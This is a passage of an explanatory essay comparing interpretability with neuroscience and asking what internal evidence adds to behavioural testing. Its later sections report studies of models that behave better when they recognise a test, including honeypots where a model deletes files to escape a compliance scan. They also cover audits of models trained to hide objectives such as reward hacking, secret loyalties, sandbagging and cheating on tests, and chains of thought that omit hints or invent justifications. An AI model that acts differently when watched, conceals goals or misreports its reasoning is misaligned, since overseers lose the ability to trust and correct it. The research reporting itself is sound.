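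A clear label therefore describes the kind of text that activates a feature, but it isn't evidence that training produced the feature or that the network uses it. The same caution applies to single neurons, so Cammarata's estimate of how many neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job would be more informative if we had the same figure for an untrained copy of the model.

### Which of these results are a problem?

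A network's weights determine the effect of every intervention on it. The results above cast doubt only on whether one shorter description of those effects should be called the network's algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a single description. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Similarly, if two explanations of a network predict the same result for every intervention, we can use whichever is more convenient. This works well for formulas that differ only in how we write them. It may also cover some rival circuits in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, searches with different inputs find circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function.

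Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of sparse autoencoders. They recommend treating the features an autoencoder finds as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. That is enough for generating hypotheses, but not for Olah's hope of showing that a model will never lie by going through a complete set of its features, because a second autoencoder might reveal a feature that the first one missed.

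This answer fails when explanations have different implications for interventions. The clock and pizza algorithms do, and someone who wants to modify a network needs to know which it uses. Chen and colleagues' two circuits also suggest cutting different connections to stop the network from performing the task.

We might then prefer the simplest explanation that is accurate enough. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, or qualities that make one explanation better than another. Unification, also on its list, means accounting for many different findings with the same principles. Simplicity is the most direct answer to Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because if we count the map as part of the explanation, a map that does all the addition itself makes the explanation far too complicated. Unification is a reason to value the shared account of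 clocks and pizzas, although the two still differ.

Simplicity helps less with exclusive-or, because each of our two algorithms needs three steps if we count "*A* without *B*" as one. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that we should reject a quite different explanation just because it has one more part. *Evaluating Explanations* acknowledges that researchers still have no agreed way to measure simplicity. Linear maps are simple by most standards, yet one produced the false carrying variable in Llama.

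We also need a reason to think that the simpler explanation is more likely to be true. Geiger and colleagues argue that networks, like people, seem to learn in ways that favour compact solutions, and that a compact algorithm is often what allows a network to handle new inputs. They accept that, with no limit on the map, a network implements every algorithm that Sutter's theorem allows, and that the map gives us a way to control the network. But they argue that most of these implementations explain little. An explanation should help us predict what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs or after more training, and it is more likely to do so if it is based on variables the network uses. The complicated map for Pythia fails this test because it did not work on new names.

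Evidence from the weights and from training can help where simplicity doesn't. In the thought experiment about gender, the weights settle the question because the added neuron has no outgoing connections. Llama has no such obvious gap, but the researchers could remove the directions and see that the model could still add. Untrained networks provide another check, because a map or label that works just as well before training is weak evidence about what the network learned. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly throughout training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. The success of the smaller maps is therefore better evidence about what the model learned, although Sutter and colleagues admit they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

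Training a network on more tasks can also reduce the number of explanations that fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, fewer explanations passed as the number of functions rose to four, with no clear change after that. Language models learn many tasks, so they may allow fewer rival explanations than a network that only computes exclusive-or, but the rival circuits in GPT-2 suggest that they still allow more than one.

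Sometimes more than one answer may be correct. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks often run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm side by side, and that some learn more complicated solutions. An explanation of a network with several copies would have to describe each copy and how they combine, so describing only a single neat algorithm would be wrong.

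## Where artificial networks differ from biological brains

Neuroscientists have worked for decades on questions much like the ones interpretability researchers ask, and they still can't explain most of what a brain does. Whether interpretability will progress as slowly depends on what has held neuroscience back. Neuroscientists may be unable to observe enough of a brain, or large networks may be hard to understand even when we can observe everything in them.

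### Olah's six advantages

Olah stresses the first explanation. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he listed six ways an artificial network is easier to study than a brain. He mostly had image-recognition networks such as InceptionV1 in mind, and some of his points apply better than others to large language models.

Researchers can record how every neuron in an artificial network responds to as many inputs as they like. The recordings contain no noise, and the neurons don't tire or change before the next experiment. Work on animals is much slower. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single neurons in a tiny worm and recorded how the others responded. They activated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, or at most 80 activations per worm. They needed 113 worms to cover 66% of the pairs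 of neurons in the head.

Researchers have all the weights of an artificial network, so they can read the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Biologists can sometimes map which neurons in a brain connect to which, but such a map, called a connectome, doesn't give the strength of each connection or always show whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. Language models are a little less simple, because their attention heads compute from the text how much information to pass from one token to another. The effective connection between two tokens therefore changes with the text, even though the weights are fixed.

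These two advantages and the ability to intervene depend on having the weights, which the developers of many leading language models don't publish. Outsiders have to work on open models such as Llama and Qwen and hope that their findings carry over to closed ones. Most of what we know about the inside of a closed model therefore comes from the company that sells it, and other researchers can't repeat the experiments.

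An image-recognition network usually has neurons that detect the same pattern, such as an edge, at every position in the picture. Its designers make these neurons share weights, so a researcher who understands one understands them all. Olah thinks people underrate this advantage. He estimates that weight sharing often reduces the number of different neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. He counts about 1,000 different neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex.

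That comparison counts each repeated detector once for the network but every neuron for the brain. Neuroscientists could also group neurons in V1 that do similar jobs, but they would have to check that the neurons were alike, whereas the copies in InceptionV1 are identical by design.

A language model also applies the same weights to every token. If it didn't, we would have to study the neurons for the first word of a text separately from those for the hundredth. Even so, GPT-2 XL has about 300 times as many different neurons as Olah counts in early InceptionV1.

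The fourth advantage is that researchers can create an input to find out what a neuron responds to. They start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron responds to whole heads, and if only an eye appears, it responds mainly to eyes. However, Olah notes that the constraints researchers use to keep the pictures readable also affect what appears.

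Constructing an input that strongly activates a neuron is harder with text than with images, because we can't change one word slightly in the direction of another and still have a text, whereas we can make a pixel slightly brighter. Researchers therefore usually search existing texts for those that activate the neuron most, and then have to work out which part of each text causes the activation.

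Interventions are still easy in language models for anyone who has the weights. Olah's examples from other networks include switching off neurons to remove trees from generated images, and making a game-playing program unable to detect one kind of enemy while it kept its other skills. The results can mislead when other components compensate, but brains have the same problem, since one region can take over from another after an injury.

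Finally, researchers everywhere can study the same artificial network. Olah and his collaborators all know one neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector, and they can build on one another's work. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron in an animal soon loses access to it, and nobody else can study that cell. Open language models give researchers the same advantage as InceptionV1, but a company can replace or withdraw a closed model at any time. For example, OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it.

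### A computer chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much complete access to a system helps researchers understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I computer. Other researchers had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate it running old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of an animal, and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

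They knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next one. An instruction might be to add two stored numbers. The unit that adds consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors help to carry out simple operations such as addition, which a particular game happens to need when it starts, but someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that it had a "Donkey Kong transistor".

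Other methods also found patterns that were real but easy to misread.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the picture on the screen | Some respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
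| Averaging the activity in each area of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the other registers | It does influence them |
| Summarising all the activity in six signals | Signals that match the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

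Interpretability researchers can make the same mistakes. A successful probe, like a transistor that responds to brightness, doesn't show that the system uses the information. If removing part of a language model stops it from doing a task, that part may do something much more general, as the "Donkey Kong transistors" do.

However, Jonas and Kording made the chip hard to understand by studying it while it started a game, which involves many operations at once. They chose not to write simpler programs for it because neuroscientists can't do the equivalent with a brain. They say that removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation, and that controlling the inputs to part of the chip might reveal an adder. Interpretability researchers can do both. They can study a network that only does modular addition, and they can swap activations to test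 a single intermediate step.

The study gives little reason to think that people can't understand artificial networks, but it suggests that more data won't reveal a mechanism to someone who has no idea what to look for. Engineers understand the chip because people designed it around concepts such as *register* and *adder*. Nobody designed the computations in a language model, so researchers may first have to find the right concepts.

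In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022) observes that her field has little evidence that its common methods identify what researchers are looking for. She argues that neuroscientists should test these methods on artificial networks first, because such networks are roughly similar to biological ones.

### What wiring diagrams have explained

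Biologists have run a related test on animals by mapping whole nervous systems. The wiring they have known longest is that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons in hermaphrodites and 385 in males. Yet *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (2019) concluded that the wiring could not predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

To investigate why, Randi and colleagues simulated the worm's neurons using the known wiring and gene expression, which they used to estimate whether each connection excites or inhibits. They then compared the predictions with their measurements. Pairs of neurons predicted to affect one another strongly did tend to have stronger measured effects. But overall the predictions were less accurate than simply predicting the average response for every pair. Agreement was still poor after they adjusted the strength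 and sign of the wired connections to fit the measurements as closely as possible.

Wiring alone does not accurately predict how a worm's neurons affect one another, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't connected to. Some of these signals take effect in less than a second. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the measurements were closer to what the wiring predicts, though still not close. Chemicals can also reverse the effect of a connection. One neuron is equipped to inhibit its neighbour with glutamate but excites it instead, because it also releases another substance.

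These measurements also have limits. The worms were awake but couldn't move around, and only 6% of the measured pairs passed a strict test for a reliable effect. Responses also varied between animals and between trials. Simulations of part of the system have done better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a simulation of a core set of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. The simulated network is biased towards moving forwards, a bias other researchers had also found.

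*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) maps about 50 million synapses between the 139,255 neurons in a female fruit fly's brain. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* calls this the first whole-brain map of an animal that can walk and see. In June 2026, researchers published a map that joins the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that local circuits near the relevant body parts often control a behaviour, with no single command centre in the brain. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes a similarly complete map of a male fly.

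Biologists have learned the most about what fly neurons do by combining the wiring with a hypothesis about its purpose. The journalist Xu Yue describes one case in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026). In 2024, researchers built an artificial network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and had it detect moving objects in videos. They could then predict the activity of every neuron in the circuit, and the predicted patterns matched recordings from real flies. The wiring showed which neurons could affect one another, and the task helped determine how.

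In November 2026, the same group presented a model of walking. They connected the nerve cord's neurons to a simulated body with 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles. When the simulated fly turned left or right, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity like that seen in living flies, and activating those neurons made it turn. These results come from a conference talk, and outside researchers were still waiting for the group to release the model.

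Realistic walking alone doesn't show that a model works like a real brain. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and colleagues connected the wiring of the worm, which has no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. They trained another network by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated body walked like a fly because the trained network had made up for whatever the worm's wiring lacked, so the model's success is not evidence about either animal. The group that modelled walking has better evidence because they compared the activity of particular neurons in their model with that of the same kinds of neurons in living flies.

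### Differences in the systems themselves

A biological neuron is more complicated than an artificial one. It sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, whose timing can matter. Its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, also do some of the computing. According to *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), inputs that arrive together on one branch can set off a local spike that lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads only about 30 micrometres.

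A single branch of a human dendrite can compute exclusive-or, which means responding to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A simple artificial neuron that fires when its total input exceeds a threshold can't do this. It must stay silent when there is no input, so its threshold can't be below zero. If each input alone exceeds that threshold, the two together also exceed it, and the neuron fires when both are present. *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that the dendrite can compute exclusive-or because its response is strongest when the input just reaches the threshold and weaker when the input is larger.

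In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how much computation a whole neuron might do by training artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron. *In the Spotlight*, from the Jerusalem brain research centre ELSC, reports that this took about 600 to 900 artificial neurons, though the number depends on how accurate the copy has to be. The original network had seven layers, but *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that four did almost as well. A living brain may not use everything such a neuron could do.

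Explaining one biological neuron may be as much work for neuroscientists as explaining a small artificial network. Interpretability researchers know exactly how each artificial neuron computes its output, but they find it hard to explain what many of them do together.

Brains also keep changing. Many of their connections end on dendritic spines, small projections that grow, shrink and disappear throughout life. Hu and colleagues report that animals both form and lose more spines in the motor cortex when they learn a new movement. Changes in neurons take anywhere from seconds to weeks, and some last a lifetime. The weights of a language model normally stay the same while people use it, so a researcher can repeat an experiment on exactly the same system. The model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, but this changes only its activations, and the effect is gone when the model starts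 again without the prompt.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the computers that train and run large language models use megawatts, although one such installation can serve many people at once. The need to save energy may have made brains easier to understand in one respect. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that widespread brain activity uses more energy, which favours keeping each computation in one place. Different regions then tend to specialise, so a neuron's location gives us some idea of what it does.

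Wiring also takes up space and energy, and brains have relatively little of it. The 139,255 neurons in the fly's brain could form about 19 billion one-way connections. Its 50 million synapses make at most 0.26% of these, since several synapses can join the same pair of neurons. In most artificial networks, each neuron has a weight for every number that enters its layer. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are closer to the fly in this respect.

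An animal's brain also controls a body and constantly receives signals from it, so the group that modelled walking needed the 96 muscles and the bristles. A language model on its own receives and produces only tokens, so researchers can record all its inputs and outputs. This becomes harder when the model controls other programs, because its outputs then change what it receives next.

The last difference is where the structure comes from. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and the brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the genome can't list the connections one by one. Instead, evolution produced rules for growing a brain, and experience further shapes its connections. Gradient descent, the usual way to train an artificial network, adjusts each weight directly to improve performance on an objective that people have written down. Researchers can save the network at any stage or repeat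 the training with one thing changed, which nobody can do with human evolution. But we can know the objective without knowing what the network has learned, as the image models that relied on anglers' fingers show.

### Features that brains and networks share

Despite these differences, artificial networks sometimes develop features like those in brains. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah writes that he used to think the resemblance was superficial. He changed his mind because he and his colleagues kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. For example, some neurons in CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name. They resemble neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person, such as the actor Jennifer Aniston.

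Olah compares this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve the same trait, as bats and dolphins both evolved echolocation. Artificial networks also converge with one another. In every image-recognition network he has studied, Olah has found neurons that respond where fine detail meets coarse detail, though some larger networks have several more specialised kinds instead of one general kind. If brains and networks develop the same features because those features are good solutions, findings about one should help explain the other.

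Olah calls his essay a rough note, and his examples come mainly from work he took part in. Networks trained on similar photographs might also develop similar features because of what the photographs contain. Shared features don't imply shared circuits, as the clock and pizza algorithms show. Olah notes that the same circuit forming twice is a much more specific kind of convergence than the same ability appearing twice.

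Neuroscientists have also used artificial networks as models of the brain. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) describes an influential 2016 review in which Yamins and DiCarlo discussed networks trained to recognise objects. Although these networks were not trained to imitate a brain, their lower layers respond to much the same things as the brain's early visual areas, and their higher layers are more like later areas.

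To compare an animal's brain with a network, researchers typically show both the same pictures. For each recorded neuron, they look for a weighted sum of the network's activations that matches the neuron's responses, then test the match on new pictures. The approach also works for sound. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that networks trained to recognise speech predict how often neurons in the hearing areas of squirrel monkeys fire, in periods as short as 20 milliseconds. At most recording sites, the best layers predicted firing better than a standard model based on the sound's loudness at each pitch. At some sites, they predicted nearly all the activity that could be predicted.

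Researchers disagree about whether predicting neurons' responses from a network's features explains vision or hearing. A supporter can say that it helps explain why the brain's neurons respond as they do. If a network that learns only to recognise objects ends up with similar responses, the task may require those responses. A critic can reply that a flexible weighted sum could fit a neuron's responses using features that merely occur together with whatever the neuron detects. Two systems can also respond similarly to ordinary photographs but differently to other images. For example, an image model that relies on skin texture would probably misidentify an elephant shown with another animal's skin.

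Olah has a related worry about experiments in which neuroscientists use a network to design pictures that should strongly activate a neuron in an animal. It is impressive if the neuron responds as predicted, but part of the picture may be there only because it activated the artificial neurons. A stricter test would use causal abstraction, with matching interventions on the network and the brain. The fly's visual system is a good place to start, since its model already assigns an activity to each real neuron. Until someone runs such a test, a good fit shows that a network and a brain respond similarly to the inputs tested, but not whether they produce those responses in the same way.

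### Two meanings of "interpretable"

In *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) point out that AI researchers and neuroscientists mean different things by "interpretable". AI researchers call a network interpretable if they can tell how its components contribute to its output. Neuroscientists who use a network as a model of the brain also require its components to correspond to something in neuroscience, such as a brain area or the feedback that later areas send to earlier ones.

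A network can be interpretable in one sense and not the other. We understand the modular addition network very well, but neuroscientists can learn little from it about how people add, because no one has matched its waves to anything in the brain. On the other hand, each layer of a network might match a different visual area without anyone knowing what the layers compute. Kar and colleagues conclude that researchers can pursue the two kinds of interpretability independently, although both use some of the same methods, such as creating pictures that strongly activate a chosen neuron.

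*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, an attendee's personal account of the 2026 neuroscience conference Cosyne, reports that Olah asked the audience to help study language models. He argued that if researchers can't understand these models, which are easier to study, they probably can't understand the brain either. The attendee agreed but thought Olah had misjudged his listeners. Many scientists who were mainly interested in intelligent systems had already moved to AI, and those who stayed in neuroscience often wanted to understand animals. For them, success with a language model would be useful mainly as a source of methods and hypotheses.

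The slow progress of neuroscience is only weak evidence about how quickly interpretability will progress. Neuroscientists want to explain a biological system, including its chemistry and development, while interpretability researchers can explain a network's computation without explaining the hardware it runs on. Interpretability researchers also have access to the system's internals that neuroscientists lack.

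### What this changes for each target

Researchers who want to explain mechanisms gain the most from these differences. They know every weight and every neuron's formula, and no chemicals carry signals outside the network's connections. A complete explanation is therefore possible in principle for small networks, and researchers have come close to one for a network that does modular addition. Biologists still can't fully explain a worm with 302 neurons, but the comparison is unfair to them because the worm has to find food, avoid danger and reproduce, while the network does only one kind of sum. For large language models, the main obstacle is finding a description at the right level even when all the data are available, as Jonas and Kording's study of a chip illustrates.

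Researchers trying to explain behaviour can run much cleaner experiments on a model than on an animal. An animal remembers earlier trials, gets tired and may be hungrier in the afternoon. Researchers can run a language model from the same starting state as often as they like and change one word of the prompt, so any change in the probabilities of its next token must come from that word. But they know less about which situations to test. A biologist can observe where flies live and what they do there, whereas people use the same language model for homework, programming and medical questions, and its developers can't anticipate every use.

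These differences make it harder to justify attributing mental states to artificial networks. When a thirsty animal goes to a stream, we say it wants water partly because its body needs water and its ancestors would have died without it. A language model has no such needs, and it learned to talk about wants from text that people wrote, so what it says about them is weaker evidence. We also have to decide whether an attitude belongs to the weights, to one running copy or to a character the model is playing, a question that rarely comes up with animals. However, researchers can test a supposed goal in a model by copying it from one run to another, which they can't do with animals.

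## What looking inside adds to watching behaviour

Someone who explains behaviour may ask what looking inside a model adds. On this view, a fault that matters will eventually show in the outputs, as it did when GPT-4o flattered its users, so researchers should find it with enough tests.

Behavioural testing works only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If a model can tell the difference and is more careful when it thinks somebody is checking, running ten times as many tests would measure its behaviour in tests more precisely but give no better idea of how it behaves elsewhere. Whether internal evidence helps in such cases is an empirical question, and researchers have had some results on it since 2025.

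### A model that recognised its tests

One of Anthropic's safety tests puts a model in 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, where it could do something wrong and apparently escape notice. In one, the model has been sharing a company's private techniques with students. The model reads emails showing that a compliance scan could uncover this, and it can delete the files first.

According to Anthropic's system card (a developer's safety report on a model), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) took no misaligned action in any of the 100 scenarios designed to tempt it to misbehave. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. But Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that it seemed to be in a test more than 80% of the time, so its answers don't show whether it had become better behaved or only better at recognising such tests.

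To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that encode recognition of a test. They took some from a sparse autoencoder, including a feature for fake or suspicious content. They found others by giving the model contrasting descriptions, such as an AI being tested and an AI in an ordinary conversation, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Then they reran the honeypots while pushing the activations away from these directions.

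Every direction the researchers tried made the model voice suspicion less often, and some also made it take misaligned actions. The most effective directions led to such actions in 8–9% of the scenarios, while most led to them in 1–5% or none. Any strong enough push might impair a model's judgement, so the researchers also pushed along ten random features with the same strength. This reduced voiced suspicion by a smaller amount and never led to a misaligned action.

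The effect varied between tests:

| Test | Model voiced suspicion | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, recognition weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests. This doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement, because even the altered model misbehaved less than Sonnet 4, which sabotaged research in over 40% of cases. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi points out that the model also improved in situations that could easily arise in real use, where it had too little context to know that it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, was more cautious and said it couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness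 of being tested (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### What the intervention leaves uncertain

The 8–9% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use, because the researchers adjusted the strength of the push to get the largest effect they could without making the model incoherent, and the figure comes from the most effective of several directions. The 0% also doesn't show that misbehaviour never happens, since if the true rate in scenarios like these were 3%, a run of 100 would still contain no misbehaviour about one time in 20.

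The push may also have changed something besides recognition. For example, a direction could combine recognising a test with a tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the contrasting descriptions don't mention good or bad behaviour, but doesn't rule it out. The push may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the company scenario, the altered model deleted the files without writing anything about whether it should, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without being pushed. But in another scenario, it wrote that using certain data would break the rules and then used the data, so in that case it hadn't lost track of the rule.

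The researchers also checked whether these features matter when nobody interferes with them. They collected 1,000 responses to the honeypots from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved occasionally. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Recognising a test therefore seems to explain a small part of why the model misbehaves in some responses and not others. Noticing a test might simply remind the model of its principles, which would involve no plan to deceive.

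Even with these doubts, the experiment gave evidence that the model's suspicion of a test affected what it did. The transcripts alone showed only that the model often suspected one. In the company scenario, the unaltered model did not mention a test when it refused to delete the files, so a reader would have had no reason to discount the refusal. Weakening its recognition of tests reversed the decision, which suggests that the model had recognised the test without saying so.

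Someone who prefers behavioural evidence would try to make the tests harder to recognise, which Anthropic also recommends, but this is difficult. Willison quotes Anthropic's reason for withholding the full results of one set of scenarios for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had written so frequently about being in a test, so the company didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

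### Recognition in newer models

The problem has grown since. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely separated tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, voices suspicion that it is being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

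In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with interpretability tools now also goes through each transcript, and a judge scores how far the internal readouts connect recognition of a test to a choice the model made. The score was high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The objection is a good one, because a judge who connects a readout to a choice is interpreting the transcript, whereas the researchers who studied Sonnet 4.5 changed the activations and observed what happened to the choice.

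Researchers can learn something about the gap between tests and real use from outputs alone. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they might be in a test. The models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes studied from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. This comparison shows that the models write different things in the two settings, but not what they would do in a real situation as tempting as a honeypot.

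### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A model's faults may go unnoticed because it recognises tests, or because it conceals them when someone asks. In the experiment described earlier, Marks and colleagues planted the objective of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by whatever works, whether or not it is what people want. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

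This shows that auditors can uncover an objective that a model conceals, but not how much looking inside the model helps them. The investigators could also search training documents, and some of the study's methods were purely behavioural, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation. A model that has learned not to reveal its objective in its own answers may still reveal it when writing the user's lines. The same people cannot repeat the experiment, because they now know the answer.

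In a similar exercise, access to inputs and outputs wasn't enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests. *AuditBench* also cites this result. It is consistent with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which argues that auditors need access to a model's internals, partly because interpretability tools help with diagnosis. But to find out how much these tools help, researchers have to give the same auditor different tools and compare the results across many models.

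### Comparing the tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark for this purpose. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another secretly tries to make users emotionally attached to it. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which made confessions much rarer than the other. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

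An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated the models in place of human teams. It could always chat with the model, and in most versions of the experiment it had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

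| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns, with prompts from a helper model | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer someone else began, with prompts from a helper model | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | Behavioural | 30.9% |
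| Pushing activations towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

The best tools were therefore behavioural. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by three to four percentage points on those with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any type of model, as Google DeepMind had found on other tasks.

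Internal tools did help in some cases. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific laws. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder helped because features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. With a tool that describes activations in words, the agent succeeded in 14 attempts, but with each of two behavioural tools it succeeded in 15. For the model that flatters researchers from Anthropic, no internal tool helped. The agent found that behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts when it had the model write the user's turns, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

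The behavioural tools did better partly because the helper model wrote many varied prompts and could follow the agent's hints. Without it, the same behavioural techniques did no better than chat. The sparse autoencoder and the tool that describes activations in words didn't have this help and read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts. An internal tool might do better with prompts as varied as the helper's. The benchmark shows which of these tools are more useful to this agent, but it doesn't establish how useful internal evidence is in general.

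The agent also made poor use of some of its evidence. When one model can't solve a programming problem, it cheats by writing code that works only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. It misread behavioural evidence too. Another model grows more and more enthusiastic, and summaries of its conversations described this, but the agent took it for sycophancy. A more capable investigator might learn more from either kind of tool.

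The benchmark favours behavioural tools in one respect, because every hidden behaviour in it appears when someone asks the right question. Behavioural tools do much worse when the auditor has little idea what to ask. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that such tools couldn't detect a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served, though this doesn't show that internal tools would have succeeded. The benchmark may also favour internal tools, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave clear traces in activations, while a fault that develops gradually in ordinary training may not.

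### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's chain of thought is behaviour, because it is part of the model's output. It also appears to describe how the model reached its answer. If these descriptions were faithful, an auditor could learn a good deal about that process without examining activations.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of this, in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when the prompt adds that a professor favours C. The hint has changed the answer, so a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. Exame reports that, on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong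 answers. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

A model that leaves out a hint has not necessarily invented its justification. Zaman and Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. A hint in favour of C might lead the model to look for reasons for C, find some and rely on them. According to Exame, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. The figures of 25% and 39% therefore measure how often models acknowledge a hint, and may underestimate how much of the written reasoning is faithful.

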